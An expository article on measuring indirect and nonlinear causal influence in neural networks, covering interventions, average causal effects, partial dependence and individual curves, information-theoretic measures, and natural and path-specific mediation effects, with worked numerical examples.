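# Measuring indirect and nonlinear causal influence in neural networks

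## What does it mean for one part of a network to affect another indirectly?

A neural network is a function composed of many smaller functions. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the input or from earlier activations, and the last layer returns an output, such as a score for each label an image might have. One part of a network has a causal influence on another if changing the first changes the second. The influence is indirect when the change passes through other parts in between, and nonlinear when the response is not proportional to the change.

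A bank may need to know how much an applicant's age affects the output of its credit model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, want to know which of many thousands of internal units produce a behavior. Both need to quantify influence, and the available measures fall into three families. Average causal effects compare the mean output under two settings of the cause. Variance-based measures give the share of the output's variation that a cause accounts for. Information-theoretic measures express in bits how much the output depends on the cause. All three treat the network as a causal system.

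### A causal model with known equations

Judea Pearl's theory of causality represents a system as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and the functions that relate them. Exogenous variables come from outside the model, while each endogenous variable is computed from its direct causes and possibly some noise. Drawing an arrow from every direct cause to its effect gives a directed graph, which has no loops in a feedforward network.

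In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of language models at Google DeepMind, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write that "the compute graph is the causal graph". In that graph, the input data are the exogenous variables, and the activations and outputs are the endogenous ones. The weights, biases and activation functions determine the equations, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) explains for simple layered networks.

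Causal influence is easier to study in a neural network than in most other systems. McGrath and colleagues point out that the researcher knows the network's causal model with certainty, down to the single parameter, can read every variable at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. An epidemiologist, by contrast, has to infer the equations from data and cannot carry out most of the interventions of interest. Researchers can also test directly how a network responds to combinations of causes that never otherwise occur. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, a general treatment from statistics, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) have to assume that such responses are known, because observation alone cannot reveal them.

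McGrath and colleagues expressly do not claim that a network learns a causal model of the world its training data describe. Knowing a network's equations is also not the same as understanding them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in an obvious sense we already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, in the form of vectors and weight tables, but that a human reader learns very little from them. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave*, intervening on a neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, so asking only whether one neuron affects another recovers the wiring diagram we already had. We also need a way to separate the strong influences from the weak ones.

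### Interventions, paths and mediators

Take a network with one input X, one hidden unit M and one output Y:

```
X ────► M ────► Y
│               ▲
└───────────────┘
```

The lower arrow is a skip connection, a wire that carries an earlier value past the intermediate unit and adds it in later. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

M = max(0, 2X − 1) and Y = X + M.

When X = 0, the unit M is 0 and so is Y. When X = 1, M is 1 and Y is 2.

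An intervention, which Pearl writes do(M = 0), forces a variable to a value regardless of what normally determines it. In the model, this means replacing the equation for M with M = 0 and leaving every other equation unchanged. Y then equals X, so when X is 1 the output is 1, a value the intact network never produces. Observing the intact network when M is 0 gives a different result, because M is 0 only when X is 0, and then Y is also 0.

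The difference between observing and intervening matters for any measure of influence. In normal operation, Y rises by 2 when M goes from 0 to 1, but it rises by only 1 when an experimenter makes the same change to M and leaves X alone. The remaining increase occurs because X affects both M and Y.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists several ways to intervene on a network: setting a neuron to zero, replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler formula, and activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of the simplest kind, fixing the value of a single unit. On the input (0, 1), a small network's first hidden unit has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting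 that unit to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the prediction to "true".

One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first changes the second while all other variables are held fixed. Geiger and colleagues require this to happen for at least one setting of the other variables, and they call the first variable a parent of the second. A connection that matters only for one rare input therefore counts as direct causation, but a connection with weight zero does not. Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the model includes. If we split a layer into two steps and add the intermediate result as a variable, a direct cause becomes an indirect one.

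In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) call any sequence of neighboring nodes a path, whichever way the arrows point, and call it a directed path if it follows the arrows. Influence travels only along directed paths. X has two directed paths to Y, the direct arrow and the route through M. M has one directed path to Y, and is also connected to it by the path M ← X → Y, which carries correlation but no influence. A mediator is a variable on a directed path between a cause and an outcome, so M is the mediator here.

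So X affects Y both directly and indirectly. Moving X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 2 if M can change, but by only 1 if M is held at 0. The remaining 1 is the indirect effect through M. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total because Y adds its two inputs. Separating them in a network that does not add its inputs requires more careful definitions.

A directed path from one node to another does not guarantee a visible effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a two-path example in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. When X = 1, forcing A to 0 changes nothing because B is still 1. When X = 0, forcing A to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. Whether A affects the output depends on the input and on the value A is forced to take, so any single number for A's influence has to be an average over inputs and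 forced values.

### Where the randomness comes from

Averages, variances and bits all need a probability distribution, but most trained networks are deterministic. Asiaee notes that a small feedforward network has no extra randomness inside, so fixing the input and the intervention also fixes all activations and the output.

The usual source of randomness is the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the network together with a distribution over inputs as the causal model. The distribution represents the behavior one wants to explain, using arithmetic prompts, for example, or images from one domain. Sampling from the model means drawing a random input, running the network on it and recording the activations. A measured influence therefore depends on both the network and the input distribution. The same unit, with the same weights, might have a large influence on arithmetic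 prompts and almost none on poetry. If the experimenter also draws interventions at random, the distribution they are drawn from needs to be stated too.

Some networks, such as the diffusion models that generate images, draw random numbers as they run. McGrath and colleagues accommodate these networks by adding an exogenous node for each source of noise. Adding noise to a network that has none may make a quantity easier to compute, but the quantity then describes the noisy network rather than the original one.

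The last source of uncertainty is how we interpret a classifier's output. For a given image, a classifier might always return 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", but we can treat these numbers as the probabilities of a random label Y. Y is then uncertain even when the image is fixed. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal et al., 2020) uses this interpretation.

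### Three settings for an indirect influence

Sometimes the indirect route lies outside the network. Suppose a credit model takes an applicant's education and income as inputs, and education raises income. If the model puts zero weight on education, editing that field alone never changes the score, but an actual change in education still would, through income. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) studies predictions from inputs of this kind and describes causal relations with Boolean equations. The network's own equations are given, but someone has to know or estimate the relations among the features. Those relations are also rarely exact, which is why general definitions such as the one in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) give each variable its own noise term.

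O'Shaughnessy and colleagues work with a different arrangement. They train a generator, a second network that turns a few hidden numbers, the latent factors, into an image, and they pass the image to the classifier under study:

latent factors → image → classifier output.

If one factor controls a shape's color, another controls its outline, and the classifier sorts by color, then changing either factor changes the image, but only the color factor changes the output. Each factor can influence the output only indirectly, through the image. The method uses a generator because editing pixels or features directly tends to produce inputs that do not occur. The paper gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. The latent factors are also statistically independent by design, which removes the common-cause problem that M and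 Y had above. The paper acknowledges that the causal interpretation depends on these modeling decisions.

In the remaining setting, the cause and mediators are all inside one network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the parts that researchers use as mediators: single neurons, whole layers, directions in the space of activations, and attention heads, which move information between word positions in a transformer (the standard architecture of language models). Each transformer layer adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, which all later layers receive. A component can affect the output directly through this sum, or indirectly by changing what later layers compute from it. McGrath and colleagues note that a component at an earlier word position can affect the output only indirectly, because its effect must pass through at least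 one attention head to reach the position where the model makes its prediction.

Bypasses like the skip connection in the small network are the norm in transformers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream gives every mediator in a transformer a bypass by construction, and that an attention head's bypass includes the other heads in its layer. These components all respond to the same input, so we can't assume they are independent, and a result that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues derive for independent factors does not automatically apply to them.

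### Entropy, mutual information and relative entropy

The information-theoretic measures build on three quantities, which the literature here expresses in bits by taking logarithms to base 2.

Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Ay (2021) describes entropy as a building block for other quantities, including the flow of information from a sender to a receiver.

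Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It equals the entropy of Y minus the average entropy that remains once X is known. If X is a fair coin flip and Y matches it nine times in ten, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Relative entropy, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)), compares two distributions over the same outcomes. It is zero when they are equal and infinite when an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. The order of P and Q matters. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4, D(P‖Q) is 0.21 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.19 bits. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

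Mutual information detects dependence of any form, but it doesn't show which variable affects the other, or whether the dependence comes from influence or a shared origin. Two units that both copy the same fair input bit share 1 bit of mutual information, even though neither affects the other. Ay and Polani address this by computing mutual information from interventions instead of observations.

Mutual information also depends on how we define the output. Suppose a classifier sees one of two equally likely images and returns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the first, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. If Y is the pair of probabilities, it identifies the image perfectly, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If Y is a label drawn from those probabilities, the mutual information for the same network is about 0.03 bits.

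### Two requirements for a measure

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues require a measure of causal influence to capture functional dependencies completely, because the functions connecting a latent factor to a classifier's output can be arbitrarily complicated. They also require it to quantify indirect relations, because all the relations in their setup are indirect. They therefore chose Ay and Polani's information flow, which is the mutual information between a cause set by intervention and the resulting outcome. Information flow is a node-based measure, meaning it covers one variable's influence on another over all paths, whereas an edge-based measure gives the importance of a single arrow.

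In the first requirement, "completely capture" presumably means that the measure is above zero whenever the outcome depends on the cause, since no single number can describe a whole function. But "depends" can be read in two ways. The cause may change the distribution of the outcome after averaging over all the other variables, or it may change the outcome only when the others are fixed at particular values, in ways that cancel in the average. A measure can meet the requirement under the first reading but not the second.

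According to O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, the first requirement rules out two common measures, the average causal effect and the analysis of variance (which splits an outcome's variance into parts due to different causes). They write that the average causal effect captures only relations between means, and the analysis of variance only relations between variances. They cite Janzing and colleagues, who make narrower claims. Janzing and colleagues object that the average causal effect reflects only the linear aspect of an influence, since a shift in the mean leaves out changes in the rest of the distribution. They also write that it is wrong to read the between-group part of the analysis of variance as the variation a cause produces when the influence is nonlinear or when the cause is statistically dependent on the outcome's other direct causes. How far the 2020 claim by O'Shaughnessy and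 colleagues holds depends on which interventions the average compares and which share of the variance one computes.

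## What does the average causal effect capture?

The average causal effect (ACE) compares the expected outcome under two interventions. For a cause X that is either 0 or 1,

ACE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)],

where E is the average over everything the intervention leaves free. If Y is also 0 or 1, the ACE is a difference between two probabilities. In the small network with the skip connection, the ACE of X on Y is 2, which includes the route through M, and the ACE of M on Y is 1, not the 2 that observation alone would suggest. So the ACE counts influence through mediators and ignores correlation from common causes. Its difficulties are with nonlinearity.

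### From a contrast to a curve

Most inputs and activations can take many values, so measuring an average causal effect requires choosing two of them to compare. *FADO* (2026), a method for estimating how strongly each feature in a dataset affects an outcome, compares one standard deviation above the feature's mean with one standard deviation below. The ranking of the effects stayed essentially the same in the paper's sensitivity analysis.

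Comparing two points like this detects a steady rise or fall but can miss a U-shape. If a model's risk score is equally high at both points and low in between, the contrast is zero. In *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021) give the examples of cholesterol and diastolic blood pressure, which have U-shaped effects, and alcohol, which has a J-shaped relationship with heart disease.

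Fitting a straight line through more points doesn't solve this, because a line through a symmetric U is flat too. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) multiplies an internal feature of an auction network by a range of factors, where 0 removes the feature and 1 leaves it unchanged. The paper uses both the average change in the output and the slope of a line through the responses.

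A single contrast can miss nonlinear changes in the mean. Computing E[Y | do(X = x)] for every value x shows them, because the resulting curve can have any shape. The ACE at x is the height of this curve above some baseline, and a single contrast is the difference between two of its points. Janzing and colleagues object that the ACE leaves out changes in the rest of the distribution, and their objection also applies to the curve because it contains only means.

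### What the average hides

For an input feature, the simplest way to estimate the curve is to set the feature to x in every row of a dataset, leave the other features alone, and average the model's outputs. Statisticians know the result as a partial dependence plot. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show how badly it can mislead when features interact. They simulated 1,000 observations from

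Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the three inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of Y in X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 when it is not. Each case occurs half the time, so the average slope is zero. A model based on decision trees learned the relationship, yet its average curve for X₂ suggested no meaningful association.

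Goldstein and colleagues plot one curve per observation, which they call an individual conditional expectation plot. Some of the curves rise steeply and others fall. They found the same pattern in real data on Boston house prices. The average curve for home age was largely flat, but the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts with more rooms per home and fall in the others.

Individual curves recover the interaction, but there is one for every observation, and a measure of influence has to be a single number. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) points out that condensing the curves also requires choosing a summary, such as quantiles or some measure of magnitude, and justifying that choice.

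The average also doesn't capture changes in spread. In the simulated example, ignoring the noise and the small X₁ term, Y is always 0 when X₂ = 0 and is equally likely to be 5 or −5 when X₂ = 1. The mean stays at 0 while the variance rises from 0 to 25. In a deterministic network, any spread that remains after we fix one input comes from the other inputs. If the fixed input's contribution were added to theirs, changing it would shift the distribution of outputs without changing its spread. A change in spread therefore indicates an interaction. But an interaction doesn't always change the spread. If the output is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, fixing one bit leaves the output's distribution unchanged.

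### Computing the curve for a neural network

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) applies the average causal effect (ACE) to trained networks to attribute an output to individual inputs. It argues that existing methods let the values of the other inputs bias the result. Its example is y = ab with a reference point of a = b = 2. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from the reference point to the actual input, attributes about 3.5 to a at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although a is 3 both times.

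Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading, but that isn't obvious. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the product ab when b is 5, and 100 when b is 100. Averaging over b gives a single curve for a, but the curve is flat if b has a mean of zero.

Their method starts by substituting the equations of the hidden layers into one another until the output is a function of the inputs alone. Influence through hidden units still counts, though the units no longer appear as variables. For an input xᵢ set to the value α, the attribution is

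ACE(α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline.

Ideally, the baseline would be a point on the network's decision boundary, where its prediction is neutral. With a fixed reference such as all zeros, the attributions depend on how the inputs were shifted and scaled. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead use the average height of the curve as α varies uniformly between the feature's lowest and highest values. If the curve is flat, the ACE is zero everywhere, as it should be.

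With this choice, the ACE averages to zero over the range, so its sign only shows whether the expected output is above or below average. Suppose a credit score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income goes from its lowest to its highest value. The ACE then runs from −0.5 to 0.5, even though more income always raises the score. If we know which interventions are likely, or have a meaningful reference value, we can use those instead.

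**The approximation.** Estimating one point on the curve by brute force requires a run of the network for every training example. To avoid this, the method approximates the network near the average input with a second-order Taylor expansion, which keeps the slopes and curvatures and drops everything finer:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H C).

Here f is the network and μ is the vector of input means, with α in position i. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ, and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs under the intervention. Tr(H C) is the sum of each second derivative times the matching covariance. The first-order terms disappear because deviations from a mean average to zero. The entries of C that involve xᵢ are zero because xᵢ is fixed, and the remaining entries come from the training data.

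For y = a + bc, the formula gives the exact average, which is α plus the product of the means of b and c, plus their covariance. For other functions, the error can be large. The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, but one of the networks in the paper uses ReLU units, which compute max(0, b) and have no curvature except at the kink. If b is −1 or 3 with equal probability, the true average of max(0, b) is 1.5, while the formula gives 1.

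Computing the Hessian is slow for large inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate the second-order correction term from the network's outputs at μ and at points slightly to either side of it. On a network for handwritten digits, this took 0.04 seconds per computation instead of 3.04. The estimate agreed almost perfectly with the exact term, but that comparison doesn't measure the error from leaving out higher-order terms.

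The last step fits a polynomial to the estimates at evenly spaced values of α, using Bayesian regression to choose its degree. The fitted polynomial, which the paper calls a causal regressor, gives the ACE at any other value without further runs. The baseline is the polynomial's average over the range, computed by integration. Where the regression is very uncertain, more values of α may be needed.

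### The 2019 experiments

The first experiment used the Iris dataset, a small collection of flower measurements. The curves showed that small petals favored one species, medium petals another and large petals a third. This pattern matched the thresholds of a decision tree trained on the same data.

A harder test used artificial sequences whose first three numbers all indicated the class. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, classified them with 98.94% accuracy. Integrated gradients assigned importance to all three numbers, while the ACE assigned none to the third. To check these results, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced each number in turn with noise in a million test sequences. The predicted class changed 1,956 times for the first number, 9 times for the second and never for the third, so the ACE was correct about the third number. The second number had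 a positive ACE even though replacing it rarely changed the predicted class. This is possible because the network's output can change without crossing the boundary between classes.

They also trained a recurrent network on flight data and examined a landing on a slippery runway. The ACE linked the plane's sideways acceleration a minute after touchdown to its acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds, which agreed with the flight recorder report. Finally, they applied the method to a generator of digit images. The hidden variable for each digit had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit appears, and two other variables controlled rotation and scale.

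The noise test is the most informative of these results because it checks the attributions against the network's behavior. Agreement with a decision tree or an accident report shows the attributions are plausible, but a network could reach the same predictions in another way.

Others have since adapted the method. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025), for example, perturbs the weights of whole layers in a controller and measures the change in its tracking error. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) uses the name "average causal effect" for a different quantity, a weighted relative entropy between output distributions. Unlike a difference in means, this quantity cannot be negative.

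### When inputs affect one another

The Taylor formula uses the training data's means and covariances for all the inputs except the one under intervention. This is valid only if forcing one input leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore assume that inputs may share common causes but do not cause one another. They drop this assumption for recurrent networks that feed their outputs back in as inputs, and instead rerun every training sequence with the forced value and recompute the means and covariances.

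Under this assumption, the average causal effect omits any effect that passes through another input. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) give an example in which parental income P determines school funding F, and both affect graduates' salaries S. Without noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². Suppose a model has learned the second equation exactly. Raising P from 0 to 1 with F fixed lowers the predicted salary by 1. If F responds, F rises by 2 and the predicted salary rises by 1. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots always show the direct effect, with the other inputs at their observed values. In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, a follow-up from the group behind the 2019 method, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the earlier work could not capture indirect effects among inputs.

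Whether this is a fault depends on the question. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, and Reddy and colleagues report that other researchers use this to defend treating the inputs as independent. The direct effect correctly describes what happens when someone edits one field of the input, but not what happens when a family's income actually rises.

Correlated inputs create a separate problem, even when none of them causes another. Setting one feature to x in every row creates combinations that may never occur, such as a flower with very long, very narrow petals. The average then includes the network's responses to inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) warns that average and individual curves can both mislead in this situation.

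### From inputs to concepts

A single pixel is rarely the cause anyone cares about. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, apply the ACE to concepts that people can name, such as the presence of a car in a photograph. For a concept C, a classifier f and an image I, the causal concept effect is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

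The motivation for measuring a causal effect is that concepts tend to occur together. If cars and bicycles often appear in the same photographs, the score for "bicycle" will be higher on images with cars, even if removing the cars would not change the score.

Intervening on a concept requires a process that generates images from concepts, and the effect depends on that process. The process must also be able to change one concept without changing the others, which is impossible if two concepts are mutually exclusive. Goyal and colleagues consider two ways to intervene. In a controlled setting, the experimenter edits the image directly and can compute the effect exactly. Otherwise, a generative model trained on images with class and concept labels produces pairs of images that differ only in the concept. One version generates both images, while the other encodes a real image and generates a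 counterpart with the concept switched.

They tested both versions on datasets where they knew the true effect. In one, the classifier distinguished horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's color. In the other, it distinguished bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. By varying how often the concept appeared in each class, they made the classifier more or less likely to rely on it.

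| Task and frequency of the concept in the two classes | True effect | Both images generated | Real image and generated counterpart | Difference without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Scenes, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Scenes, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
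| Scenes, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The last column compares the classifier's average output on images with and without the concept, and it overstates the effect every time. Generating both images gives an estimate close to the true effect. Starting from a real image is much less reliable, and in the third row it misses nearly the whole effect. A generator can also learn the same correlations that the method is meant to remove, for example by adding cars when asked for bicycles. Goyal and colleagues propose checks for this, such as adding a random dummy concept and confirming that its estimated effect is near zero. They acknowledge that passing the checks doesn't prove an estimate correct.

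For text, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, specify the generator themselves instead of learning it. They define a structural causal model of concepts, such as a job applicant's race and qualifications, and a language model turns the concepts into a document. When they change a concept, the concepts downstream of it also change, so the result includes mediated effects that Goyal and colleagues exclude by holding the other concepts fixed. Because all the random choices stay the same, Toker and colleagues can also compute the exact effect for each document before averaging. The effects are exact only for this synthetic process, and real applications may differ from it.

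### A specific change in familiar units

The ACE remains widely used because its results are easy to interpret. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) notes that it keeps the outcome's units, so an effect on spending is measured in dollars. Its sign also gives the direction of the effect. An information measure can show that income affects a credit score by 0.2 bits, but not whether a higher income raises or lowers the score.

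The ACE also describes the effect of a specific change. Schamberg and colleagues argue that, for someone deciding whether to give up smoking, the resulting reduction in cancer risk is more useful to know than the number of bits that smoking and cancer share. Because the experimenter sets the cause's value, the ACE does not depend on how often that value normally occurs, though it does depend on the distribution of the other inputs. Information measures are usually small for a rare cause, however large its effect.

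The cancellation described above also requires effects in opposite directions. Suppose raising an input never lowers the output, whatever the other inputs are. If the average output is the same at two values of that input, then switching between them has no effect in any case with positive probability. The curve for such an input can still understate how much the effect varies from case to case, but it cannot be flat if the input affects the output in any of those cases.

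## How can direct and mediated effects be separated when the network is nonlinear?

Mediation researchers call the average causal effect the total effect, because it covers every route from cause to outcome. In the small network, where Y = X + M, holding M fixed was enough to split the total effect into direct and indirect parts. If the output also contains the product of X and M, the direct effect measured this way depends on the value at which we hold M. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) gave definitions that also work for nonlinear models.

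### Controlled and natural effects

Let M(x) be the value M takes when X = x, and let Y(x, m) be the output when an experimenter sets both X and M. The controlled direct effect of changing X from 0 to 1 is

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)].

There is one controlled direct effect for each value m at which the mediator is held fixed. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when everyone takes the same dose of aspirin. A manufacturer who wants to remove the side effect needs to know how well the drug would work if each patient took as much aspirin as they would without the drug, an amount that varies from person to person.

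The natural direct effect answers the manufacturer's question by keeping M at each individual's own baseline value:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

The nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)) is the output under X = 1 when M has the value it would have had under X = 0. Natural and controlled direct effects can differ completely. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin is not.

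No controlled version of the indirect effect exists. Holding M fixed blocks the path through M, but there is no variable on the direct arrow to hold. Pearl instead leaves X at its baseline and gives M the value it would take under the change:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

In a study of sex discrimination in hiring, with men as the baseline, the direct effect is the change in male hiring if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change in male hiring if men had the qualifications that women have.

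These quantities are hard to measure in people, because we can't find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment without treating that patient. In a neural network, we can measure them with activation patching. We run the input with X = 1, store the value of M, and then run the same input with X = 0 while overwriting M with the stored value.

### The linear case

Suppose M = αX + noise and Y = βX + γM + noise, with independent noise terms. Raising X by one unit raises M by α, which raises Y by αγ, so the indirect effect is the product of coefficients αγ. The direct effect is β whatever value M is held at, so the controlled and natural direct effects are equal. The total effect is β + αγ. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, describe this linear model as the most widely used in mediation analysis.

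In a network without nonlinear activation functions, the effect along a path is the product of the weights on it, and the total effect is the sum of these products over all paths. With ReLU units, the product gives the path's effect only while the same units stay active, and which units are active depends partly on the other paths.

### Direct, indirect and interaction

Write Yₐᵦ for the average output when X = a and M has the value it would take under X = b. With a binary cause there are four such averages, and they define three effects:

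- pure direct effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀
- pure indirect effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀
- mediated interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

Adding the three lines gives Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, the total effect. The mediated interaction is the part that appears only when X and M change together. It is zero whenever the output adds a contribution from X to a contribution from M, however nonlinear each contribution is. The small network has a nonlinear mediator, M = max(0, 2X − 1), but no mediated interaction. Replacing its output function gives other results:

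| Output | Total effect | Pure direct | Pure indirect | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + M | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X + M + XM | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(X, M) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, M is a backup for X. Either one alone raises the output to 1, so the two pure effects add up to more than the total effect, and the interaction is negative.

Published definitions of the "natural indirect effect" differ on whether to include the interaction. Pearl's definition fixes X at 0 and excludes the interaction, which gives the pure indirect effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) fixes X at 1, which gives Y₁₁ − Y₁₀, the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. It notes that X can also be fixed at 0. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) traces the term "total indirect effect" for this sum to Robins and Greenland. It also says that Pearl adopted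 the same definitions, but his 2001 paper defines the indirect effect differently.

For max(X, M), the pure indirect effect is 1 and the total indirect effect is 0, because changing M is sufficient to raise the output but not necessary. One researcher could report that M carries the whole effect and another that it carries none, and both would have calculated correctly. If the output needs both signals, as in a multiplication gate, the pure indirect effect is 0 and the total indirect effect is the whole effect. Researchers who report an indirect effect therefore need to state the value at which they held X fixed.

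Only some pairs of these effects sum to the total effect. The pure direct effect must be paired with the total indirect effect. Pearl's theorem uses the other pairing, in which the total effect equals his indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, where X returns to 0 while M keeps its value under X = 1. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of Pearl's direct and indirect effects.

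All of these quantities are differences between means, so effects in opposite directions can still cancel. Schamberg and colleagues start from the same definitions and replace the means with information measures.

### Continuous causes

Total effects have two convenient properties. Moving X from 1 to 0 has the opposite effect of moving it from 0 to 1, and the effects over two adjoining intervals add up to the effect over the whole. Kawakami and Tian point out that natural direct and indirect effects generally have neither property. In one of their examples, cigarettes X raise blood pressure M one for one, and the severity of heart disease is Y = X²M. X is relative to a reference level, so it can be negative. Splitting each total into the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect gives:

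| Change in X | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The direct effects over the two halves of the interval add up to 1, but the direct effect over the whole interval is 0, because each calculation holds M at its value at the start of the interval it covers. M is held at −1 for the whole interval, but at 0 for the second half.

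Kawakami and Tian solve this by dividing the change in X into infinitely small steps. Within each step, the interaction between X and M is a product of two tiny changes, so it vanishes, and the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total. Integrating each effect over the interval gives the cumulative natural direct effect and the cumulative natural indirect effect. M's reference value now moves along with X. In the example, the direct and indirect parts have slopes of 2x² and x² at x, so two-thirds of the effect is direct in each of the three intervals. The cumulative direct effect is 2/3 for each half and 4/3 for the whole.

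This restores both properties but hides the interaction. When X goes from 0 to 1 in this example, changing X alone or M alone does nothing, so the entire effect is mediated interaction. The cumulative effects divide it two to one here and equally when Y = XM, but neither split shows that both changes are necessary.

The split also depends on how the model behaves at every value in between, and for a network those values may be inputs that never occur. In a deterministic model, the calculation is a version of integrated gradients that follows the curve of M against X instead of a straight line. The method also needs derivatives, so it can't handle a perfect backup. If Y = max(X, M) and M is an exact copy of X, the two are tied at every point and the local effects don't exist. For causes with discrete, ordered levels, Kawakami and Tian add up the effects of single steps and average the forward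 and reverse directions to restore the symmetry.

One application of the method used data on 224 male smokers from the Framingham Heart Study, with body mass index as the mediator between cigarettes per day and heart rate. Increasing from 20 to 40 cigarettes per day had an estimated total effect of 0.524. The pure direct effect was 0.955 and the pure indirect effect was 0.161, which leaves a mediated interaction of −0.592. The cumulative direct effect was 0.586 and the cumulative indirect effect was −0.062, and each equaled the sum of its values for the increases from 20 to 30 and from 30 to 40 cigarettes. The 95% confidence interval for the total effect ran from −1.5 to 2.2, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how smoking affects heart rate.

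### Several mediators

Suppose there are two mediators, M₁ and M₂, and M₁ also affects M₂. X then has four paths to Y: the direct arrow, one path through each mediator alone, and X → M₁ → M₂ → Y. A path-specific effect is the effect along one path or a chosen set of paths. Holding M₁ and M₂ fixed can't isolate the last path, because both have to change along it. Pearl's general definition switches arrows instead of variables: each unit receives changed values along the chosen arrows and baseline values along the others. For the path through both mediators, the average output is

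E[Y(0, M₁(0), M₂(0, M₁(1)))],

and subtracting the baseline output gives the effect. M₂ receives the new value of M₁, while Y receives the old one.

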